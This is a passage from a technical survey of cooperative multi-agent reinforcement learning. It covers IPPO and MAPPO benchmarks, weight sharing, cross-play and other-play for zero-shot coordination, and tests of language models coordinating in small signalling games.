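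Extra information during training may not help. A critic is a network that estimates returns to guide an agent's policy updates. *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared critics that see only one agent's action with critics that see the joint action, using 50 runs per method on the climbing game. Both kinds led to the shadowing problem. A critic that sees the joint action can learn that (a, a) gives a reward of 11, but each agent's policy update averages over what its partner currently does, so the expected update is the same with either critic. The joint-action learners of Claus and Boutilier had the same limitation. Optimism also works with networks. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports a return of 275 for its optimistic method in the climbing game, and 150 to 175 for the methods it was compared with.

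The climbing game is still used as a test. *QSIM* (2026) includes a version with relabelled actions and notes that many algorithms get stuck at safer equilibria. *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (Corrado and Hanna, 2025) identifies another way policy-gradient learners can miss the optimum, even when the average reward favours the right action. In its example, two agents earn 12 each if both play A and 2 each if both play B. If they differ, the one who played A gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a uniformly random partner, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so both agents should move towards A.

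But suppose they update after four rounds and happen to mismatch in all of them, which has a 1 in 16 chance. An agent that has tried both actions has then earned 0 every time from A and 6 every time from B, so it moves towards B. This can happen even if each agent has played A and B exactly twice, because it depends on how their choices line up. During training, Corrado and Hanna use a central sampler that raises the probability of joint actions the agents have tried too rarely. In their experiments, which include the climbing and penalty games, this made the agents 10% to 20% more likely to converge to an optimum. However, the agents no longer choose their training actions separately, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents.

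Games with two agents and three actions each are much simpler than most practical tasks. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) tested neural-network learners on a larger problem for which they could compute a near-optimal centralized solution. Four agents each inspect and repair one component of a deteriorating system, and they observe its condition only imperfectly. When the system needed all four components, each agent only had to look after its own, and the learners' costs were on average within 0.3% of the near-optimal solution. When any one working component was enough, whether a repair was worth its cost depended on what the other agents repaired. Costs then averaged 10.3% above the near-optimal solution, and even the best method was 6.3% above it. The gap also grew with redundancy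 when the researchers changed the penalty for system failure or removed the fixed cost of starting a repair.

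## Experiments on large simulated tasks with neural networks

Independent learners with neural networks often miss the best joint action in the climbing game, which has only nine joint actions. Yet similar learners win simulated battles with many units on each side, sometimes more often than methods that use central information. The tasks and the way researchers trained the agents each explain part of this difference.

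Much of the evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is within a fixed range of it. The game's built-in AI controls the enemy units. Researchers usually report the percentage of battles the team wins.

### Independent PPO

Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, tested independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO) on SMAC. Each agent has a policy and a critic $V$, which estimates the return from the agent's own observation $z$. The error in the critic's estimate at step $t$ is

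$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(z_{t+1}) - V(z_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the team's reward. A weighted sum of this error and later ones gives the advantage $A_t$, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of the action divided by the old one. The policy update then maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A_t\big)$$

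The clip function replaces ratios below 0.8 with 0.8 and ratios above 1.2 with 1.2. If an agent took an action with probability 0.5 and it turned out well, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 0.6. If the action turned out badly, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.4.

The main comparison was with MAPPO, which uses the same kind of update but gives the critic the full state during training. The table shows median win rates after 10 million steps.

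| Map | Battle | IPPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2m_vs_1z | 2 marines against 1 zealot | 100% | 100% |
| 3m | 3 marines on each side | 100% | 99.9% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 stalkers and 5 zealots against 3 stalkers and 6 zealots | 90% | 80% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 60% | 9% |
| corridor | 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 80% | 0% |

The MAPPO figures come from another group's paper, so differences in tuning may explain some of the gap. However, when Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave the critic the full state in their own code, win rates dropped substantially on several hard maps. IPPO also beat QMIX, which uses the full state to help learn a value for the team's joint action, on the three hard maps in the table.

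They attribute much of this success to clipping, which may block harmful updates when partners change. Without clipping, the learner did poorly on all six maps they tried, and lowering the learning rate instead did not help as much. These results show that clipping matters, but they don't establish that it works by protecting agents from their partners' learning, since clipping can also stabilize a single learner.

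Their other explanation is that a battle may let agents coordinate through a series of easier decisions, whereas the climbing game requires a single simultaneous choice. In a hunting game with a penalty for failed joint attempts, IPPO did show relative overgeneralization, so clipping alone does not prevent it.

### What the agents shared

In these experiments, each agent's policy and critic received only that agent's observations, but all agents shared the same policy weights $\theta$ and critic weights $\phi$. The algorithm adjusted these weights to reduce the sum of the agents' losses, so each update used every agent's experience. Something has to collect that experience, compute the update and give the new weights to every agent. This is centralized training for decentralized execution, even though no critic receives the full state. Amato accordingly treats weight sharing as a way of adding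 centralized information to independent learners.

Sharing weights does more than pool data. In the game where either match earns 10, let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities of a0 and b0. With separate policies, the agents might start at $p = 0.6$ and $q = 0.3$. The gradient then pushes A towards a1 and B towards b0, so at first the agents move towards a mismatch. With shared weights and identical observations, $p$ always equals $q$, and the expected reward is

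$$10p^2 + 10(1-p)^2$$

Gradient ascent from any starting point other than 0.5 now leads to a match. As with shared random numbers, this works only if the agents' action labels agree. If B's labels are swapped, the expected reward becomes $20p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 5. The agents can then exceed 5 only if the network receives an input that distinguishes them, such as an agent number.

Recent work with language models takes sharing further. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), one model plays every member of the team during training, though it receives separate rewards for different parts of its messages. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains all its language-model agents on one advantage for the whole team, without estimating each agent's contribution, and mentions IPPO with shared weights as a precedent. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor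 Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) describes a team of language models as a Dec-POMDP in which each model has its own policy parameters. The formal model fits all these arrangements because it does not specify whether local policies share weights.

### Separate updates and joint improvement

Peshkin and colleagues' theorem about separate gradient ascent does not guarantee that a large step improves the return. Suppose two robots stand at a doorway that fits only one. The team earns 10 if exactly one robot goes and nothing otherwise. If each goes with probability 0.48, the expected reward is 4.99. If one robot alone raises its probability by 20%, to 0.576, the expected reward rises to 5.03. If both do, it falls to 4.88. Each robot's change stays within the clipping limits and would raise the expected reward if the other robot's probability stayed the same.

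The joint policy can also change much more than any local policy. If every agent raises the probability of its action by a factor of 1.2, the probability of the joint action rises by a factor of 2.5 with five agents, 6.2 with ten, and 137 with 27, the team size on one SMAC map.

In *Model-Based Decentralized Policy Optimization*, Luo, Jiang and Lu (2023) object that methods such as IPPO rely on single-agent theory, which assumes that a small policy update hardly changes how often the agent visits each state. This assumption may fail when many agents update at once. Limiting every agent to tiny updates would help but would make learning much slower.

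To address this, each agent learns a model of its own surroundings. The model predicts the next observation and reward from the current observation, the action and a hidden variable $z$, which stands for what the agent cannot see, including its partners' policies. As the partners learn, only the probabilities of $z$ have to change. The agent predicts how these probabilities will change next from their recent changes, and trains on real experience extended with simulated steps.

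Luo and colleagues did not let agents share weights because they held that decentralized learning should not allow it. In two football tasks, they compared their method with independent TRPO, a relative of IPPO that limits the size of each policy update differently. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in a goal, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Independent TRPO | Model without prediction of changes | Full method |
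|---|---|---|---|
| Run and Pass | 48% | 53% | 57% |
| 3 vs 1 with Keeper | 27% | 30% | 36% |

The standard deviations are between 2 and 5 points, so the gain from prediction alone is less certain than the gain from the full method. The full method beat IPPO in all six robot-control tasks, but in some of them the version without prediction did about as well as IPPO or worse.

The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than these results. Luo and colleagues prove that an improvement in the learned model carries over to the real task if it exceeds a bound proportional to the model's errors and the size of the policy change. The bound multiplies the sum of these terms by $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, this factor is 20,000. If the terms add up to 0.01, the improvement must exceed 200, although no return can exceed 100.

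### Detecting a change from the return

An agent could also try to detect changes and then decide whether to trust its old experience. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) tested this in a task where a speaker sees which landmark is the goal and a listener has to go there. Halfway through 40,000 training episodes, they changed either the reward function or the landmarks' colours.

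The PPR detector averages the last eight returns, measures how sharply this average changes, and raises an alarm when recent changes have a different distribution from earlier ones. The experiments compare PPR with two variants, one that tests the averaged returns directly and one that tests the raw returns.

| Change | Detector | Average delay in episodes | Alarms before the change |
|---|---|---|---|
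| Reward function | PPR | 251 | 10.7 |
| Reward function | Averaged returns | 104 | 298.3 |
| Reward function | Raw returns | 18,424 (1 of 3 runs) | 0 |
| Landmark colours | PPR | 262 | 8.3 |
| Landmark colours | Averaged returns | 52 | 300.3 |
| Landmark colours | Raw returns | 4,178 (1 of 3 runs) | 0.3 |

The short delays for averaged returns are weak evidence that the detector responded to the change. About 300 false alarms in 20,000 episodes is one every 67 episodes, so an alarm would usually follow soon after the change even if the detector had not responded to it. PPR raised a false alarm only about once every 2,000 episodes, so its delays of around 250 episodes probably reflect the change. It still raised eight to eleven false alarms before each real change, and there were only three runs per condition.

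The experiment does not show whether an independent learner could detect its partners' learning. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva used MADDPG, a method with centralized critics, and imposed abrupt changes from outside. The new reward function created a different Dec-POMDP, whereas a partner's learning leaves the Dec-POMDP unchanged. A partner's learning is also usually gradual, and a detector that uses only returns cannot distinguish it from a change in the task.

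### IPPO and MAPPO since 2020

Later comparisons do not consistently favour MAPPO or IPPO. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, trained both on a revised version of the StarCraft challenge for 10 million steps and found nearly identical win rates. *TABX* (2026), which introduces another battle simulator, reports that both do well in most scenarios but that IPPO does better in three (crossfire, vsrangers and ambush). In *CoRe-MARL* (2026), where agents redistribute resources across a network of centres, MAPPO did clearly better, averaging a return of −5.68 over the last 100 training episodes, against −17.81 for IPPO.

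Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained IPPO and MAPPO without weight sharing on 32 tasks, using ten random seeds. MAPPO had the higher median return on 29 tasks and IPPO on 3. The table lists all three of IPPO's wins and some of MAPPO's.

| Task | MAPPO's return minus IPPO's |
|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with 4 agents (ant_4x2) | +3,487.9 |
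| Humanoid robot with 2 agents | +397.3 |
| Speaker and listener | +1.60 |
| Random 5-unit battles (SMAX V2) | +0.372 |
| Fixed battle 2s3z (SMAX V1) | +0.009 |
| Fixed battle 10m_vs_11m (SMAX V1) | −0.150 |
| Card game Hanabi | −1.313 |
| Cooking game Overcooked V2, demo_cook_wide | −7.188 |

SMAX is a faster imitation of SMAC. Returns have different scales in different tasks, so they are comparable only within a task. Some of MAPPO's leads, such as the one on 2s3z, are too small to matter. Central information may help more when agents do not also share weights, but we cannot isolate the effect of sharing from this comparison because these tasks also differ from the StarCraft maps of 2020 in other ways.

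### Tasks that agents can solve without looking

A cooperative task may be formally partially observable without requiring agents to use their observations. If a battle always starts the same way and every action has a fixed effect, the team can do as well as possible by replaying a fixed sequence of actions. Ellis and colleagues tested whether SMAC works like this by training policies that received only the time step and the agent's number.

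On four maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, these "open-loop" MAPPO policies did as well as policies with normal observations. On others, such as 8m_vs_9m, they did worse but still won often. MAPPO and QMIX both failed to learn a good open-loop policy on only four maps: 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and corridor. The last three are also the hard maps on which IPPO beat MAPPO in 2020, so replaying a fixed sequence does not explain IPPO's best results, though it may well explain high win rates on easier maps.

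SMACv2 gives each team a random mix of units and random starting positions in every battle. Open-loop policies did not learn to win on any of the new maps, so agents must respond to what they see. Responding to what they see does not by itself require them to rely on information that only a partner has. In the original SMAC, units can see further than they can shoot, so a unit can usually see every enemy it might attack.

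Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder variant in which, once one agent spots an enemy, its partners may be unable to see that enemy for the rest of the battle. With six agents against five enemies, MAPPO and QMIX nearly solved several maps when every agent could see the enemies in its range. When only the first agent to spot an enemy could see it, both methods struggled to reach even modest win rates.

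Agents can also do well without observations by settling on a convention. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, had four IPPO agents with separate weights play a game in which each chooses an action and predicts the others' actions. The team's reward is the share of correct predictions. With observations, agents with memory scored 9.97 and those without scored 9.59, both close to the maximum. Agents with no observations, not even the time step, still scored 8.94 and 9.23, because they had settled into fixed, easily predicted patterns of action.

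When partners with fixed rules replaced two of the agents, scores dropped to between 4.0 and 4.8. New agents then trained alongside two partners that cycled through actions from a random starting point. Agents with memory learned to predict these partners, those without memory did worse, and those without observations failed. The networks could therefore learn to use observations and memory when the task required them.

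### Memory and private information

Tessera and colleagues (2026) tested 37 common benchmark scenarios for several such requirements. They counted memory as useful if agents with memory earned significantly higher returns and their actions depended on their histories. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) applies a related test to choose tasks for single agents. The other three columns give the number of scenarios in which Tessera and colleagues detected a dependence between agents.

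| Benchmark | Memory improves the return | A partner's history helps predict an agent's action | Simultaneous actions are linked | A partner's past affects later actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle tasks (MPE) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Robot control (MaBrax) | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
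| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

Memory improved the return in fewer than half of the scenarios. This is unsurprising in Overcooked V1, where the agents see the whole state. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards but their own, so remembering past hints should help, and the lack of improvement may reflect a weakness of the learning methods. A failure to benefit from memory therefore does not prove that memory is useless to the best joint policy.

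The second column is harder to interpret. It rests on the conditional mutual information

$$I(h_i;\, a_j \mid h_j)$$

which measures how much agent $i$'s history reveals about agent $j$'s action beyond what agent $j$'s own history reveals. With a fixed joint policy, this is exactly zero, because a local policy uses only the agent's own history and private randomness. The positive estimates must therefore come from errors in the estimation or from incomplete summaries of the histories. They may still say something about the tasks. The measure was positive in only one of five layouts of Overcooked V1 but in nine of eleven layouts of V2, which its designers built to hide information from teammates. Even so, it does not directly show that agents need their partners' private information.

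The last column avoids this problem because it leaves out agent $j$'s current observation. A partner's past actions can affect what agent $j$ sees now, and therefore what it does.

### How a team earns its return

Two teams can earn nearly the same return while coordinating quite differently. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) built a task in which agents choose jobs at different places, travel to them and carry them out. If several agents choose the same job, the nearest one keeps it and the others lose a turn. They compared pairs of learning methods in nine versions of the task. In 121 of 276 comparisons, the two average returns were within 1% of each other, but in 38 of those, one method's agents lost at least twice as many turns as the other's.

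A large ratio can come with a small loss, so a further experiment penalized conflicts during training. In a version with 5 agents and 12 jobs, the penalty reduced the rate of conflicts by 22.4% for one centralized method, 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for independent Q-learning. Measured without the penalty, the return changed by less than 0.4% in each case, so the conflicts were mostly harmless by the task's own standard. Someone who cared about wasted effort for other reasons would need a different reward function.

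Cardei and colleagues also looked at two established benchmarks. In a foraging task where some food requires several agents to lift it together, MAPPO, IPPO and independent Q-learning all had returns between 0.981 and 0.990 under partial observability. The Q-learners had about half the failure rate when trying to lift food, and collected it about 20% faster.

A low rate of interference between robots can simply mean that they are doing very little. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, only 0.16% of movements were blocked when the robots were trained with MAPPO, compared with 2.27% with IPPO. But the MAPPO team made 0.12 deliveries per episode, while the IPPO team made 2.71.

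### What a high return establishes

In the formal model, a benchmark score estimates the expected return $J(\pi)$ of the trained joint policy. It shows that local policies with at least that return exist and that a particular training procedure found them. A 90% win rate on a StarCraft map is also at most 10 percentage points below the best possible, because win rates can't exceed 100%. A return of 3,000 in a robot-control task gives no such bound unless the optimum is known. The score also doesn't indicate whether each agent learned independently or one algorithm trained them all with shared weights.

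## Experiments that pair agents trained separately

Benchmark returns usually come from self-play, in which agents are tested with the partners they learned with. In practice, an agent may have to work with partners from another developer, as when cars from different manufacturers share a road. Those partners may have learned a different joint policy, even if both developers' agents reached the highest possible return on the same task.

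### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a one-step game. Two agents each choose one of ten levers at the same time. If they choose the same lever, they receive a reward of 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Otherwise, they receive nothing.

Two agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers and earn 1 every time. A second pair, trained separately, also settles on one of the nine, but the payoffs don't favour any particular one. If an agent from the first pair plays with an agent from the second, they match with probability $1/9$, for an expected reward of about 0.11. If all four agents had learned to choose the tenth lever, the reward would be 0.9.

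Mixing the two strategies doesn't help. Suppose each agent chooses the tenth lever with probability $p$ and otherwise picks one of the nine at random. The expected reward is

$$0.9p^2 + \frac{(1-p)^2}{9}$$

This curve bends upwards, so its maximum is at one of the ends, in this case $p = 1$. The tenth lever would be the best choice even if it paid only 0.12. But a method that maximizes the ordinary return never selects it, because both agents choosing it is a Nash equilibrium but not team-optimal.

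The argument depends on what the two developers have in common. If both can see numbers on the levers, they can agree on lever 1 and earn 1. If they cannot agree on anything, the tenth lever is a poor choice with a partner from ordinary self-play, which never chooses it. Treutlein and colleagues point out that an agent trained to do well with many self-play partners would learn to pick among the other nine levers at random.

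Hu and colleagues study an intermediate case they call zero-shot coordination. Developers may agree on a learning algorithm but not on the policies it produces, and the agents get no further training once they are paired.

### Cross-play

Cross-play tests agents with partners from separate training runs or from other developers. Let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be the joint policies from two runs. For two agents, the cross-play score is

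$$XP(\pi,\pi') = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_1,\pi'_2) + J(\pi'_1,\pi_2)\right]$$

The cross-play return has two terms because each run can supply either agent 1 or agent 2. Researchers usually train one method several times with different random seeds and put the returns of all pairings in a matrix. The diagonal holds the self-play returns, and the other entries hold the cross-play returns.

In the earlier game, either match earns 10. If two runs end at (a0, b0) and two at (a1, b1), all four diagonal entries are 10. Of the twelve off-diagonal entries, four are 10 and eight are 0, so their average is 3.33. The gap between 10 and 3.33 shows how much these agents rely on conventions from their own run.

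### Other-play

Hu and colleagues try to close this gap with a method called other-play, which uses the symmetries of the task. A symmetry $\phi$ is a relabelling of states, actions and observations that leaves all the probabilities and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any reordering of the nine equal levers is a symmetry, which makes $9! = 362{,}880$ of them. Other-play maximizes the expected return with a randomly relabelled partner:

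$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

If both agents always choose lever 3, random relabelling can move the partner's choice to any of the nine interchangeable levers, so this policy scores $1/9$. Relabelling never moves the tenth lever, so agents that both choose it score 0.9. In an experiment with 30 seeds, other-play agents earned 0.9 both in training and with partners from other runs.

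The objective also measures what happens when both agents' labels are random. Relabelling both agents in the same way never changes their return, so a second random symmetry $\phi_1$ can be applied to the whole pair. Agent 2's policy then goes through $\phi$ first and $\phi_1$ second. The combined relabelling is again uniformly random and does not depend on $\phi_1$. Hence

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1,\phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi_1), \phi_2(\pi_2))\right]$$

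The training program draws a new relabelling for each agent at the start of every episode and shows the agent the task in those labels. Any self-play method can then train the agents.

### Results in Hanabi

Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a card game in which players rely on hints about their own hidden cards. The team plays cards of five colours in ascending order and can score at most 25 points. Swapping colours leaves the game unchanged, which gives $5! = 120$ symmetries. The base method was SAD, a self-play algorithm for Hanabi. Some agents were also trained to predict whether a card was playable. Each row of the table averages over twelve agents, with three seeds for each of four network designs.

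| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores are almost identical, but the cross-play scores differ greatly. Plain SAD agents had developed private codes. One agent used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard the first card, while an agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card. The extra task does not involve symmetries, but it raised cross-play scores more than other-play did.

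Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two agents. They averaged 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents trained from other seeds, so a good cross-play score within one method does not guarantee good play with people.

Other-play did less well in later Hanabi experiments. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, found that it lowered average cross-play for all three methods they tried, for example from 14.12 to 11.35 for SAD. They trained every method for the same number of epochs, which may have been too few for other-play. Cross-play scores correlated strongly (0.874 to 0.905) with how often the new partner would have acted like the training partner. Replacing a fifth of the partner's actions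 with random ones late in training raised cross-play from 13.55 to 15.72 for independent Q-learning. For SAD, the gain was 0.58, which was smaller than the standard error.

### Tasks without shared labels

The argument for other-play assumes that developers share no labels. Hu and colleagues left this assumption informal, and Treutlein and colleagues make it precise. Two Dec-POMDPs are isomorphic if one-to-one maps between their agents, states, actions and observations preserve the starting, transition and observation probabilities and the rewards. For example, in the game where either match earns 10, swapping the names of B's actions produces an isomorphic game in which (a0, b1) and (a1, b0) earn 10. A symmetry is an isomorphism from a task to itself.

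In the label-free coordination game, the players are the developers, and their strategies are learning algorithms.

1. Each developer receives a randomly relabelled version of the same task.
2. The developer's algorithm produces a joint policy for that version.
3. The developer keeps only one agent's part and translates it back into the original labels.
4. The agents play together, and every developer receives their return.

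The label-free coordination problem is to find the algorithm with the highest expected return when all developers use it.

Other-play does not always solve this problem, because its objective can have several incompatible maxima. Treutlein and colleagues show this with a game of two levers and two rounds. The reward in each round is 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and the agents see each other's first choice before the second round. The levers have no labels, so both agents have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again either by both repeating their choice or by both switching.

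| After a match in round 1 | Expected total over both rounds |
|---|---|
| Both repeat | 0.5 |
| Both switch | 0.5 |
| One repeats, one switches | −0.5 |

After a mismatch, the agents choose at random again and average 0. Repeating and switching both maximize the other-play objective. If half of all training runs produce agents that repeat and half produce agents that switch, the expected total for two agents from different runs is 0.

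The remedy is a tie-breaking function, which ranks the maximizing policies without depending on labels. Treutlein and colleagues train several policies with other-play, score each with a fixed, randomly initialized neural network, and keep the highest-scoring one. Before scoring, they number the actions in each history by order of first appearance, so "left, left" and "right, right" both become "0, 0". They prove that other-play with suitable tie-breaking is optimal in the label-free problem, and that no developer gains by using a different algorithm. In their experiments, choosing among up to 32 policies brought cross-play close to the optimum.

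Treutlein and colleagues doubt that the label-free problem captures the aim of zero-shot coordination. Developers who must all use the same random network have in effect agreed on an arbitrary convention, which the problem was supposed to rule out. A rule such as repeating whatever worked before is easier to defend, but some tasks have no such rule.

In another of their games, only agent 1 has a task in the third round, which makes the two agents distinguishable. If the agents fail to match in the first round, the team can then guarantee a match in the second by having one particular agent switch. Which agent switches is purely a matter of convention. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to choose at random, but this earns less reward, so no optimal solution to the label-free problem has them do so.

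They suggest that developers should be allowed to share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how much such details matter for other-play. They wrote 22 versions of one training program, varying features such as the network type and the learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that did well enough in self-play. In Yokai, a cooperative game proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, agents averaged 4.89 with partners from other runs of the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions.

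The details they varied therefore made almost no difference. The comparison does not rule out ties like the one between repeating and switching, because such ties would lower both averages. The same team wrote all the versions, so they probably differ less than versions by unrelated developers would.

### Language models that play with strangers

Language models can read a description of a task and act without training on it. Hayler and colleagues (November 2026) tested whether the models can coordinate this way in nine small games. In Cat and Dog, a game from earlier research, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. A wall separates them, but Alice can turn on a light on Bob's side.

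| Alice's choice | Bob's choice | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| End the game | None | 1 |
| Remove the wall, at a cost of 5 | Name the visible animal | 5 |
| Leave the light off or turn it on | Guess correctly | 10 |
| Leave the light off or turn it on | Guess wrongly | −10 |
| Leave the light off or turn it on | Decline to guess | 0.5 |

A team with an agreed code earns 10 every time, whether the code is "on means cat" or "on means dog". Without an agreement, Bob guesses correctly half the time, for an average of 0. If $q$ is the probability that Bob reads the light correctly, a signal followed by a guess earns $20q - 10$ on average, which exceeds the safe 5 from removing the wall only if $q$ is above 0.75. Strangers, for whom $q$ is 0.5, should therefore remove the wall.

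In the main test, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast each played all nine games with another instance of the same model. The table shows the average score, with the percentage of failed episodes in brackets. An episode fails if its score is at or below the game's threshold, which is 0 in Cat and Dog. The columns marked "principles" show results when both players also received shared written advice, described below.

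| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast | Grok, principles | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2, principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 (53%) | 5.00 (0%) | 4.50 (9%) | 5.00 (0%) |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 95.80 (4%) | 50.00 (0%) | 82.71 (16%) | 50.00 (0%) |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | 82.01 (8%) | 49.64 (4%) | 76.95 (14%) | 49.91 (2%) |
| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 (23%) | 8.22 (5%) | 8.92 (10%) | 7.64 (18%) |
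| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 7.80 (21%) | 7.78 (3%) | 7.88 (20%) | 7.20 (13%) |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.69 (14%) | −15.86 (30%) | −13.00 (10%) | −13.72 (10%) |
| Narrow Tunnel | −5.58 (0%) | −5.94 (0%) | −8.92 (2%) | −8.38 (2%) |
| Matrix Game | 0.62 (34%) | 0.97 (3%) | 0.78 (22%) | 0.84 (16%) |
| Permuted Levers | 6.08 (2%) | 6.28 (2%) | 7.24 (2%) | 6.88 (2%) |

Hayler and colleagues count both models as failing in seven of the nine games, all but Narrow Tunnel and Permuted Levers. Their standard is strict because they expect almost no failures in games this simple. For example, Grok's 4% failure rate in Ad-Hoc Conventions represents two episodes out of 50. That game is a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, and Grok's average score of 95.80 is far above the 50 it would get by playing safe in every round.

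The failures in Cat and Dog are harder to excuse. When GPT-5.2 played Alice, it removed the wall about 75% of the time. After Hayler and colleagues told it that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it turned on the light whether it saw the cat or the dog, so Bob learned nothing from the signal. Identical copies could earn 10 if the model always found the same code natural, but GPT-5.2 had no consistent code. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the copies only had to make the same choice, whereas here one copy has to send a code that the other can read.

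Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "light on" to mean a cat, so it coordinated well with itself. In one game where GPT-5.2 played Bob, GPT-5.2 decided that the light naturally meant a dog.

Newer models did not reliably do better. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, Grok 4.5 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11%. At the lowest setting, they removed it 0%, 26% and 6% of the time, respectively. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe action almost every time.

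### Wording and written principles

The tuple identifies actions only by arbitrary symbols, but language models respond strongly to names. Hayler and colleagues changed the description of Cat and Dog without changing the Dec-POMDP. When they renamed "light on" and "light off" to "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the wall more often and Qwen3-14B removed it less often. Translating the description into German also changed the models' behaviour.

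Names can also help agents coordinate. Hayler and colleagues asked five models to write programs that play both roles, then paired programs from different sources. Like Cat and Dog, the game Tiny Hanabi Fixed has two equally good codes, worth 10, and a safe option, here worth 8. The table gives average scores over the five models.

| Source of the two players | Cat and Dog | With principles | Tiny Hanabi Fixed | With principles |
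|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same program | 9.75 | 5.50 | 9.87 | 8.80 |
| Two programs by one model | 2.41 | 4.55 | 9.53 | 7.47 |
| Programs by different models | −0.51 | 4.46 | 9.53 | 7.10 |

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the cards are 1 and 2 and the useful actions are A and C. The models tended to match A with 1 and C with 2, which let programs by different models score well above the safe score of 8. In Cat and Dog, the names suggest conflicting codes. Some programs paired the cat with "on" because it comes first alphabetically, while others treated "off" as 0 and paired that with the cat. The alphabetical order would also be reversed in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

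Hayler and colleagues argue that the wording of a task description should not affect an agent's policy if the underlying Dec-POMDP stays the same. That is right if the agent's partner may have read a different description. But if both have read the same text, its wording is shared information, and ignoring it can lower their score, as it does in Tiny Hanabi Fixed.

The written principles serve as an agreed learning algorithm. An agent following them should reject any policy that relies on a signal that an equivalent one could replace, or on roles that the players could swap. In a further test of Cat and Dog with four models, all 16 pairings scored exactly 5 with the principles. Without them, average scores ranged from −1 to 7, although each pairing played only five games.

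The principles can also make agents too cautious. In Ad-Hoc Conventions, they cut Grok's average from 95.80 to 50, because the agents played safe in every round instead of establishing a code in the first few. In Brittle Bridge, where the bridge collapses if both agents stay on it too long, each agent sometimes waited for the other to go first. An automated search later found a shorter set of principles that improved Grok's results further. This set favours actions that make sense under several interpretations the partner might have.

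Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion the same month in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026). Their language models also write policies as programs, but then refine the programs using feedback from self-play. The resulting programs achieved the best cross-play results so far on Overcooked V2 and Yokai. In Hanabi, agents given a written account of human players' conventions did better than earlier methods when paired with a bot that follows such conventions. Refining the programs may explain part of the difference from Hayler and colleagues' results, and so may the different games.

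### Agreeing during the episode

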